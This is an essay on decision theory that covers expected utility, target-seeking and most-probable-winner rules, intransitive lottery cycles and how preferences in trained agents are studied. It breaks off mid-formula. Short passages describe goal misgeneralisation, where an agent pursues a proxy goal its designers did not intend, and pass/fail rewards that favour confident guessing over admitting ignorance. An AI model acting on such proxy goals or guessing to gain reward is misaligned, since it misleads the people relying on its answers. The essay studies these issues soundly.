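# Choosing by the probability of success: intransitive preferences and whether trained agents have them

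## Expected utility, transitivity and rules that rank by probability

Decision theory studies how agents, including people, firms and computer programs, choose or should choose among options with uncertain results. In expected utility theory, the standard account, an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Some other rules rank options by a probability, either the chance that an option reaches some target or the chance that it turns out better than the alternative. Using the same target for every option gives a consistent ranking, but comparing each option with the alternative can lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Expected utility theory rules out such preferences, which are called cyclic or intransitive.

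### Lotteries and utilities

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on the rivals of expected utility, pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. Its average payout is 180 dollars. People rarely value money in strict proportion to its amount, however, so the theory works with a *utility function* U, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

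EU(L) = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

Expected utility is a probability-weighted average, so the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6. If she takes her umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she gets wet if it rains and otherwise walks dry and free. With utilities of 0 for "wet", 5 for "encumbered" and 10 for "free", taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

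### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences and derived the numbers. They set out conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries. Write A ⪰ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B. In the modern form the axioms are these:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A. Someone who cannot rank a monk's life against a libertine's, and does not think them equally good either, violates it.
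- *Transitivity*: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C. A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to bread must prefer soup to bread.
- *Continuity*: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Take £100, £40 and nothing. Some chance of the £100, perhaps 45%, must be worth the same to the agent as £40 in hand. A person who takes the £40 however small the risk of getting nothing violates continuity.
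- *Independence*: A ⪰ B exactly when a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, for any C and any p above zero. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

Many people violate independence when the prizes are money rather than drinks, as in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. In the first choice, one option pays £1000 on green or blue, the other pays £1200 on green alone, and red pays nothing under either. The second choice is the same except that red pays £1000 under either option. Many people take the £1200 gamble in the first choice and the guaranteed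 £1000 in the second. Independence forbids this switch, because the two choices differ only in what red pays, and within each choice red pays the same under both options.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also shows how to construct this function. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any outcome x is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

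### Why a single score cannot cycle

Suppose an agent gives every option a score v and prefers whichever option has the higher score. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then v(A) > v(B) and v(B) > v(C). So v(A) > v(C), and the agent cannot also prefer C to A, which would complete a cycle. This holds whether the score is expected utility, the worst possible payout or any other number, as long as each option keeps the same score whatever it is compared with. Strict preferences can therefore form a cycle only if the agent's evaluation of an option depends on the alternative.

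### Three rules that rank by a probability

The *fixed-target rule* picks the option with the highest probability of reaching a target t that does not depend on the options offered. Its score is

v(X) = P(X ≥ t)

where X is the lottery's uncertain outcome. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, describes someone who has 29 dollars and badly wants a toy that costs 30. This person is happy to stake 9 dollars against 1 on a fair coin. The bet cuts the average holding from 29 dollars to 25, and it raises the chance of affording the toy from zero to one half.

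Often the agent does not know the target exactly. Government contractors frequently have exact specifications to meet, as Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, observe, while commercial firms must guess what their customers will require. The *random-target rule* replaces t with an uncertain target T:

v(X) = P(X ≥ T)

Suppose a seller thinks the target T is equally likely to be 10 or 30. A product that always scores 20 then has a 50% chance of meeting the target, and so does a product that is equally likely to score 0 or 40. A seller who ranks products by this probability is indifferent between the two. If T is statistically independent of the product's score x, the probability of meeting the target has the form of an expected utility, with P(x ≥ T) in place of U(x).

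The proviso can fail, for example when the options are investments and the target is a real income, because inflation affects both the nominal return and the sum the investor needs. Some kinds of dependence leave the ranking unchanged, though. People raise their hopes when offered a promising prospect, and Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent whose target is a weighted average of the option's own outcome and an earlier, independent target. An outcome meets this blended target exactly when it meets the earlier one.

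Under the *most-probable-winner rule* the target comes from the other option. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, defines the preference as follows:

A is preferred to B when P(A > B) > P(B > A)

The rule prefers whichever of two independent lotteries is more likely to give the better outcome, and ties count for neither. It uses only the order of the outcomes, so the walker would take the umbrella under both sets of utilities, since taking it gives the better result whenever it rains. Suppose A pays £10 for certain, and B pays nothing with probability 0.6 and £1000 with probability 0.4. The rule picks A, which gives the better outcome with probability 0.6, although B pays £400 on average. Because the rule compares options in pairs and gives no option a score of its own, its preferences can cycle.

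One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if its chance of exceeding any given amount is at least as high, and for some amount is higher. A coin toss between £10 and £30 dominates a coin toss between £10 and £20. Anyone who prefers more money to less and maximises expected utility will choose the dominating lottery. An agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule will also choose it if the lotteries are statistically independent, so the rule's cycles don't come from ignoring obviously better options. Blavatskyy derives the rule from axioms that include completeness, continuity and respect for dominance. He leaves out transitivity and weakens the independence axiom. An agent that follows the fixed-target rule can be indifferent between a lottery and one that dominates it. With a target of £15, for example, both coin tosses succeed half the time.

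### How often A wins and how often an agent picks A

P(A > B) is the probability that the outcome of lottery A exceeds the outcome of lottery B. It is easy to confuse with a *choice probability*, which is how often an agent picks A over B when asked repeatedly, because both are numbers between 0 and 1 assigned to a pair of options.

In the earlier choice between a certain £10 (A) and a 40% chance of £1000 (B), P(A > B) is 0.6 for every agent. The choice probability for A, however, depends on the agent. It is 1 for an agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule without error and 0 for one that maximises average money. An erratic agent might pick A 70% of the time for reasons unrelated to either calculation.

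The two numbers coincide for one kind of agent. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) study a decision maker who draws one sample from each lottery and picks the lottery with the higher sample. This agent picks A with probability exactly P(A > B), which is 60% in the example. They compare it with an older model by Block and Marschak, in which the agent has several complete rankings and draws one at random for each choice. If the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with equal probability, the agent picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Its more frequent choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent.

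Three people who each hold a different one of these rankings would produce the same majorities. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, therefore warns that older tests based on choice shares can give false conclusions about transitivity when participants' true preferences differ.

### Preferences read from choices

Researchers who attribute preferences to a trained system usually make a modest claim. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether a language model is conscious or feels pleasure. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to carry out the task it picked, because they considered a choice with a consequence better evidence than a stated opinion. Some philosophers hold that utility measures a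 real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others hold that it is just a convenient way to represent preferences. Descriptions of a system's "utility" in this report need only the second reading.

LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, points out that an agent that maximises expected utility and an agent that tries to meet an independent random target can make the same choices in every case. An observer who sees a consistent ranking therefore cannot tell which kind of agent made the choices. A cycle rules out both, as long as the observer has excluded noise and shifting rankings.

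Some apparent preferences come from the way the experimenter asks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reads choice probabilities directly from a model's next-token probabilities and sets conditions for treating them as stable preferences. The model should put all its probability on the labels of the offered options. If it is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the one listed first, each label should get half. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their models and had to correct for them.

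The usual defence of completeness is that an agent must act, and by acting ranks one option over another. A forced-choice experiment, which accepts only "A" or "B", builds in that assumption and so cannot test it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends" to moral dilemmas, leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports their frequency separately.

### What training rewards and what the agent prefers

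A *training objective* is the quantity that a training process rewards. The preferences a system shows after training may differ from the objective, and may extend to choices that the objective does not cover. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents to walk through small mazes to an object of a given colour and shape. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, but for the 108 agents in the main analysis, no training maze held more than one object at a time. Brown and Young then put 276 pairs of objects into new mazes and counted how often the agent reached each object first across 100 runs per pair.

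Training never rewarded any particular choice between two objects, yet the agents acquired something close to a consistent ranking. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the data, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The wrong predictions could reflect near-ties or real cycles, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. The agents also never chose between lotteries, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would handle risk.

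Wang and colleagues report a similar gap in language models, which tend to choose the shorter version of a tedious task even though developers often reward them for doing tedious work. They tested finished models and did not train any, so their explanation of where the preference comes from is more speculative than Brown and Young's.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces it to proxy goals, which lead to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. If situations that separate the two goals are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal loses almost no reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained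 to predict whether code is correct. Two goals can produce the same predictions in training but different ones on code written to deceive.

The most-probable-winner rule could be a proxy of this kind. An agent trained for average payoff might learn to pick the likelier winner if that option also had the higher average payoff in nearly every training choice. Conversely, a program rewarded only for beating a rival might still take the size of the payoffs into account when it chooses between gambles. To tell which criterion a trained agent uses, an experimenter has to offer it lotteries that the two criteria rank differently.

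## A gambler who needs to reach a target

Suppose a gambler has 25 units and needs 100. A casino offers a game in which each bet has a 0.4 chance of winning the amount staked and otherwise loses it, so bets lose a fifth of their stake on average. Someone who wanted the highest average wealth would not play. A gambler who follows the fixed-target rule has to play, because ending with 25 units is no better than ending with none when the target is 100.

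### Bold play and timid play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved this problem in a 1965 book. They proved that when the odds are against the gambler, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the goal than *bold play*, in which the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist compares bold play with *timid play*, staking one unit at a time until the gambler reaches the goal or goes broke.

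The bold gambler first stakes all 25 units. With probability 0.4 this gives 50 units, and the gambler stakes all of those too. The chance of winning both bets is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For timid play, let p be the chance of winning a round, q = 1 − p, x the starting sum and a the goal. If p and q differ,

P(success) = ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

Here q/p is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁴. The formula also covers larger constant stakes if money is counted in units of the stake. Betting 5 at a time is then timid play from 5 units to 20.

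| Stake | Chance of reaching 100 | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | about 6 in 10¹⁴ | 125 |
| 5 units | 0.2% | 25 |
| 25 units | 12.3% | 2.5 |
| Bold play | 16% | 1.4 |

The gambler always finishes with 0 or 100, so the average final holding is 100 times the chance of success. It also equals the starting sum minus the average loss, which is a fifth of everything staked along the way. If S is the average total staked,

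P(success) = (25 − 0.2 × S) / 100

Timid play stakes an average of 125 units in total, over many small bets, and loses practically all of the gambler's 25. Bold play stakes 25 units and then, 40% of the time, another 50. The total stake averages 45 units, of which the gambler loses 9 on average. That leaves an average of 16 units, which means a 16% chance of reaching 100. The gambler does best by staking as little as possible in total, and no strategy can give more than a 25% chance of reaching the target.

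If the chance of winning a round were 0.6, one-unit bets would be better than bold play, succeeding 99.996% of the time instead of 36%. Siegrist shows that timid play is optimal for bets in whole units whenever the game is fair or favourable. So the gambler plays boldly because the odds are poor and money is short, which doesn't require any liking for risk.

Even in unfavourable games, bold play may not be the best strategy if the casino limits the stakes. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains an earlier result by Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth that applies when the chance of winning a round is very small. If the limit is 30 units, the goal is 100 and the gambler holds 49, staking 29 gives a better chance of reaching the goal than staking the full 30. A gambler who stakes 30 and loses has 19 left, and three straight wins then bring 38, 68 and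 98. A gambler who stakes 29 and loses has 20 left, and three straight wins bring 40, 70 and 100.

### A utility function with one step

Each betting strategy amounts to a lottery over final holdings, and the gambler ranks these lotteries by the chance of having at least 100. This is expected utility with an unusual utility function:

U(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and U(x) = 0 if x < t

If outcomes that reach the target t have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the expected utility of a lottery X is P(X ≥ t), the probability that it reaches the target. The fixed-target rule therefore maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms, including transitivity.

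Below the step in the utility function, losing more money does not lower the agent's utility, so an agent that is behind will accept terrible odds if they offer some chance of success. An agent that already holds 100 units has nothing to gain, so it turns down a bet with a 99% chance of a million if the other 1% would leave it with 99 units. The agent is also indifferent to any surplus, so it values a half chance of 100 the same as a half chance of 1000.

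The economist Charles Manski studied this rule under the name "utility mass". Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, considers its main defect to be that it ranks too many options as equal, including some where one dominates the other. He proposes breaking ties with further criteria. The gambler could first compare the chances of reaching 100 and, if they are equal, compare averages. This ranking is still transitive, but it is not continuous. The gambler now prefers 99 units to nothing, but prefers any chance of 100, however small, to 99 for certain, so no mixture of 100 and nothing is as good as 99 without being better.

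Manski also shows that a higher target makes an agent more willing to take risks. Suppose two agents can each choose between £20 for certain and a coin toss that pays £40 or nothing. An agent with a target of £15 takes the £20, and one with a target of £30 takes the coin toss. An observer who saw only the second agent might think it chose the coin toss because it likes gambling.

### A target the agent does not know

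Few real targets are as definite as the gambler's. Suppose a traveller must pay a fare that she remembers only vaguely. She thinks it is £20 with probability 0.5, £30 with probability 0.3 and £60 with probability 0.2. Having £20 gives her a 0.5 chance of being able to travel, £30 gives 0.8 and £60 gives 1. These three numbers serve as utilities:

U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

where T is the unknown fare. Offered £30 for certain or a coin toss between £20 and £60, she compares 0.8 with the average of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75, and takes the £30. The coin toss pays £10 more on average, but the certain sum is more likely to get her home.

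The traveller is following the random-target rule. When the target is independent of the options, averaging U(x) over a lottery's outcomes gives the chance of meeting it:

P(X ≥ T) = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of X, so the rule is as consistent as the fixed-target rule.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, also prove the converse. If an agent maximises expected utility over a limited range of money, and its utility function is continuous and rises with the amount, the function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then has the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the chance that a random quantity is at most x, and one can treat that quantity as the agent's target. The agent chooses as if it wanted the best chance of doing at least as well as the same lottery in every comparison.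 Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to Savage's version of the theory, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities.

On this reading, the difference in utility between £20 and £30 is the chance that £30 meets the target but £20 doesn't. For the traveller that chance is 0.3. Someone whose target is more likely to be low than high gains less and less from each extra pound, and so avoids risk. Bordley and LiCalzi consider a target that is probably close to the agent's present wealth. The utility function is then S-shaped, steepest in the middle, and the agent is cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same pattern in people. As the agent becomes surer of its target, the S steepens towards the gambler's single step.

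It is less clear what the target would be in ordinary life. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three possibilities: a minimum that the agent knows only roughly, the value of walking away from the choice, or the prize that someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They admit that none fully convinces them. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the target is, but it is no evidence that people have such targets in mind.

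### Targets that depend on the options

An agent can violate expected utility because its target is not independent of its options, but this alone does not produce cycles. For example, suppose a fund manager wants to beat a market index that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Fund A returns 1 when the index returns 0, and 11 when it returns 10. Fund B returns 11 when the index returns 0, and 1 when it returns 10. Each fund is equally likely to return 1 or 11, so the two have the same expected utility, which depends only on a fund's own returns. The manager prefers A because it always beats the index, while B beats it half the time.

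Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, study rules of this sort, which rank options by their probability of beating a benchmark that may be correlated with them. Even if a fund is correlated with the index, its probability of beating the index is the same whichever fund the manager compares it with, so the manager's preferences cannot cycle.

The agent might even adjust the target to the lottery it is evaluating. Castagnoli and Li Calzi show how this could explain choices like those in the urn example, where many people prefer the £1200 gamble in one choice but the guaranteed £1000 in the other. Suppose people lower their target when a lottery looks attractive, as if preparing for the worst. A lower target makes them more cautious. The options in the second choice are more attractive because a red ball now pays £1000, so people become more cautious and prefer the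 guaranteed sum. Such an agent violates independence, but its preferences can't form a cycle because it still gives each lottery a single score.

### Ranking by the median

A fixed-target agent chooses an amount and compares the chances of getting at least that much. An agent can also choose a probability and compare amounts. Ranking lotteries by their medians does this with a probability of one half, because the median is the smallest outcome x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least one half. Other probabilities give other *quantiles*. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that the lowest quantile is the worst possible outcome and the highest is the best, so these rules range from extreme caution to extreme optimism.

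Preferences based on medians are transitive, since each lottery has only one median, but they violate independence. Suppose an agent chooses between £40 for certain and a 60% chance of £100. The medians are £40 and £100, so the agent takes the gamble. Now suppose that, whichever option it picks, the agent has a 20% chance of getting nothing and an 80% chance of getting that option. The first option now pays £40 with probability 0.8, and its median is still £40. The second pays £100 with probability 0.48, so its median drops to zero, and the agent switches to the first. An agent with a fixed target would not switch, because the change multiplies both options' chances of success by 0.8. Median-based preferences also violate continuity, since a mixture of £100 and nothing has a median of £100 or zero, never £40.

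Like the most-probable-winner rule, the median rule and the fixed-target rule use only the order of the outcomes, but neither can produce cyclic preferences. Something else must therefore cause the most-probable-winner rule to cycle.

The median has defenders despite these violations. *Median utility rather than mean?*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, discusses whether agents should maximise median utility. The post notes that a median maximiser will refuse "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Some lotteries with very large possible payoffs have no mean, but a median maximiser can still rank them.

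The obvious objection is that a median maximiser ignores anything with a probability below one half. It would pay nothing to insure a house against a 1% risk of fire. The usual defence is that it should choose a policy for many decisions at once, because over many similar gambles the median total approaches the mean total. Take a bet that gains £2 with probability 0.4 and loses £1 with probability 0.6. The agent declines a single bet, which has a median of −£1, but accepts a hundred of them, which have a median total of £20, from 40 wins and 60 losses. This defence works well for small, repeated gambles. It helps little with insuring the house, because most owners never have a fire, so the premium lowers the median outcome over a lifetime as well as over a year.

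### Is a target-seeking agent a satisficer?

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often set a standard and take the first option that meets it, without searching for the best. Such an agent is called a *satisficer*. Writers on AI are interested in satisficers because an agent that accepts a good enough outcome might be less dangerous than one that always pursues a better one.

Participants in a LessWrong debate considered a version in which the agent maximises the probability that its utility exceeds a certain level. Others replied, correctly, that this agent is an ordinary maximiser, because it maximises the expected value of a new utility. The new utility is again a step function, equal to 1 when the old utility exceeds the level and 0 otherwise.

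Giving an agent a target may not make it modest. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the target ignores any surplus but still tries to reduce the chance of failure. With a 99% chance of success, it will use whatever resources it has to reach 99.9%, and then 99.99%, unless it also takes into account the resources it uses. Simon's satisficer, by contrast, stops searching once it finds an acceptable option. Its choice can depend on the order in which it meets the options, so one cannot read its choices as a ranking.

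### Programs trained to win or to pass

Some systems have been trained with the gambler's step function as their reward. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from games that counted only as wins or losses, whatever the margin. A program that maximises its chance of winning will choose a move that wins by one point 99% of the time over a move that wins by 20 points 95% of the time. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point in the first game of their match. One would expect narrow wins from a program that gives up points for safety, but a single close game is weak evidence of this.

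AlphaGo is not a most-probable-winner agent in the sense that matters here, even though it has an opponent. Its options are its own possible moves, which it does not play against each other. Each move has a single probability of leading to a win.

Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with similar rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1, released in January 2025, partly with automatic checks of whether a final answer was correct or a program passed its tests. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is the probability of passing, and a solution that barely passes gets the same reward as an elegant one.

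Such a reward also favours guessing. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, a model with a 5% chance of guessing right has a higher expected reward if it guesses, for the same reason that the gambler with 25 units should bet. If the developer deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would have the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeded one half. Under both schemes, the reward for an answer doesn't depend on what the alternatives were, so neither gives a model any reason to form cyclic preferences. Whether a model trained this way adopts the target as its own goal is a separate question, as the agents in Brown and Young's mazes showed.

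### When the rival option sets the target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi showed that an agent that maximises expected utility compares lotteries A and B with the same third lottery and prefers the one more likely to match or beat it. Under the most-probable-winner rule, the agent instead compares A and B directly with each other.

An option's chance of success then depends on its rival, because the target changes with the rival. A certain £20 has a 0.6 probability of beating a lottery that pays £100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, but a 0.3 probability of beating one that pays £30 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing.

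The proof that preferences based on a single score cannot cycle combined v(A) > v(B) with v(B) > v(C), which required v(B) to be the same number in both. When the rival sets the target, the first comparison uses B's chance of beating A and the second its chance of beating C. These chances can differ, so the inequalities no longer combine, and C may be more likely than not to beat A.

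## Three lotteries that beat one another

Three small lotteries are enough to make this happen. Each pays one of three amounts, in pounds, with equal probability:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9
- B pays 1, 6 or 8
- C pays 3, 5 or 7

The example comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training language models. The same numbers have long appeared on sets of trick dice.

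If the draws are independent, any two of the lotteries have nine equally likely pairs of outcomes. A beats B in five of the nine, because 2 and 4 each win against 1, and 9 wins against anything. B beats C in five, because 6 wins against 3 and 5, and 8 wins against anything. C beats A in five, because 3 wins against 2, while 5 and 7 each win against both 2 and 4. An agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the preferred lottery wins with probability 5/9 each time.

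Each lottery pays £5 on average, so an agent that maximises average money is indifferent among them. The cycle doesn't depend on the averages being equal. If A paid £900 instead of £9, its average would rise to £302, but it would win the same comparisons as before, and an agent that chooses by the probability of success would still prefer C to A.

An agent with a fixed target doesn't have this problem. If it needs £3, it picks C, which always pays at least that much. If it needs £6, it picks B, and if it needs £9, it picks A.

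### A different utility function for each comparison

For the traveller, the utility of a sum was the chance that it covered the unknown fare. Here the rival lottery's payout replaces the fare. Write F_Y(x) for the probability that lottery Y pays x or less. If ties are impossible,

P(X > Y) = E[F_Y(X)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. So each comparison is an ordinary expected-utility calculation, but the utility function comes from the rival lottery.

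| Comparison | Utility function | Utilities of the first lottery's outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | F_B | 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 5/9 |
| B against C | F_C | 0, 2/3, 1 | 5/9 |
| C against A | F_A | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 5/9 |

An increase from £2 to £4 adds no value under F_B, because both amounts beat only B's lowest payout, but under F_C it adds a third of the whole scale.

An agent that always used one of these functions would rank the lotteries consistently. If a tie counts as half a win, F_B gives scores of 5/9 to A, 1/2 to B and 4/9 to C, so the ranking is A, B, C. F_C gives the ranking B, C, A, and F_A gives C, A, B. The three people in the earlier example had these same rankings, and their majority preferences formed a cycle.

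### What happens when all three are on offer

Now suppose the agent can choose any of the three lotteries and wants the one with the highest draw. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, A wins in 10, B in 10 and C in 7. C wins less often because it never pays more than £7, so it loses whenever A pays £9 or B pays £8.

Suppose the agent picks A. If someone then removes B, the agent switches to C, which beats A five times in nine. Theories of choice usually rule out this switch. Under a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, removing an option that the agent didn't choose should not change its choice between the others.

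The most-probable-winner rule compares only pairs, and it gives no best option here because each lottery loses to another. The agent could compare two lotteries, discard the loser and compare the winner with the third. But as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), whoever sets the order then controls the result. If the agent compares A with C first, C wins and then loses to B. If it compares B with C first, B wins and then loses to A.

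### Lotteries that depend on the same events

Lotteries can also form a cycle because of how their outcomes are matched across states of the world. Suppose there are three possible states, each with probability 1/3, and the one that occurs determines what every lottery pays.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 1 |

D beats E in states 2 and 3, E beats F in states 1 and 3, and F beats D in states 1 and 2, each with probability 2/3. Yet all three lotteries pay £1, £2 or £3 with equal probability, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent among them. If the draws were independent, an agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule would be indifferent too, because each lottery would win as often as it lost.

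Munos and colleagues also assign the payouts of A, B and C to shared states. The lotteries pay 2, 1 and 3 respectively in the first state, 4, 6 and 5 in the second, and 9, 8 and 7 in the third. A still beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the probability of winning rises from 5/9 to 2/3. They interpret the states as three people who each score three responses, so this is another majority cycle among people with consistent rankings. Such cycles have been known since the eighteenth century and are called *Condorcet's paradox*.

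In a cycle of three lotteries, the probabilities that each beats the next cannot all exceed 2/3. If A beats B and B beats C in a given state, C cannot beat A in that state. At most two of the three wins can therefore occur together, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In longer cycles, the probabilities can all be higher. For example, twelve options ranked on twelve equally important dimensions can form a cycle in which each option beats the next on eleven dimensions. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that it would be very tempting to call one option better than another if it won on eleven of the twelve.

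### How strong a cycle of independent lotteries can be

The limit is lower when the lotteries are independent. In a 1959 paper, the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula proved that in a cycle of three such lotteries, the smallest of the three winning probabilities is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. They applied the result to the strength of randomly chosen steel bars.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave an example in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that shows where this number comes from. Lottery X gives a small gain with probability p and otherwise a large loss. Y gives nothing. Z gives a small loss with probability p and otherwise a large gain. X beats Y with probability p, and Y beats Z with probability p. Z beats X unless X gives its small gain and Z gives its small loss, so Z wins with probability 1 − p².

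| p | X beats Y | Y beats Z | Z beats X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |

Samuelson had a p just above one half in mind. Raising p makes the first two wins more likely and the third less likely. The smallest of the three winning probabilities is highest when p = 1 − p², which gives p of about 0.618. Steinhaus and Trybula's theorem means that no three independent lotteries can make the smallest probability higher than this.

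The winning margins in a cycle can also be very small. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (Easlick, 2026) presents three nine-sided dice, numbered only from 1 to 9, that form a cycle with each beating the next in 41 of 81 cases, the smallest possible majority. An agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule without error prefers the likelier winner just as firmly at 41 in 81 as at 5 in 9.

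### Scoring pairs of outcomes

Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, developed a theory in the 1980s that covers both expected utility and the most-probable-winner rule. In *skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility*, a function φ(x, y) gives the agent's strength of preference for outcome x over outcome y. The agent prefers lottery X to an independent lottery Y when the average of φ over all pairs of outcomes is positive:

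Σ P(X = x) P(Y = y) φ(x, y) > 0

"Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the two outcomes reverses the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). "Bilinear" means that if either lottery is a mixture of two others, the score is the weighted average of the scores those two would get.

If φ(x, y) = U(x) − U(y), the sum is the difference between the two expected utilities, and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If φ is 1 when x is larger, −1 when y is larger and 0 for a tie, the sum is P(X > Y) − P(Y > X), which gives the most-probable-winner rule. For A against B, this sum is 1/9.

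Under expected utility, the advantage of £9 over £5 plus the advantage of £5 over £1 equals the advantage of £9 over £1. Under the most-probable-winner rule, each of these advantages is 1, so they don't add up this way. Only SSB agents whose advantages don't add up can have cyclic preferences, and some of those agents still have consistent preferences.

*Regret theory*, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 and David Bell proposed independently in the same year, uses a similar function. A person who has chosen one option learns which state has occurred and compares what she got with what the other option would have given her. She anticipates this comparison when she chooses. Her score for X against Y is

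Σ P(s) φ(x_s, y_s)

where x_s and y_s are what the two options pay in state s. For independent lotteries this is the same sum as before. When the lotteries share their states, it counts only the pairs of outcomes that can really occur together. A regretful person can therefore prefer D to E, or E to D, even though the two have identical distributions. An agent that applies Fishburn's formula to the distributions alone has to be indifferent.

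Regret theorists usually assume that large differences matter disproportionately, so that missing out on £2 is more than twice as bad as missing out on £1. This reverses the cycle. D is ahead of E by £1 in two states and behind by £2 in one. An agent that counts wins prefers D. An agent that adds up the money gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is indifferent. If the agent squares each difference before adding, D's score is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so it prefers E. The same calculation favours F over E and D over F. The direction of a cycle therefore suggests whether an agent neglects large differences or exaggerates them.

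### A mixture that no lottery beats

Suppose two players each choose one of A, B and C, and the higher draw wins. If the first player reveals her choice, the second can answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and so win with probability 5/9. The first player can protect herself by choosing at random.

Let her choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and count a tie as half a win. Against an opponent who holds A, she wins with probability

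a/2 + 4b/9 + 5c/9

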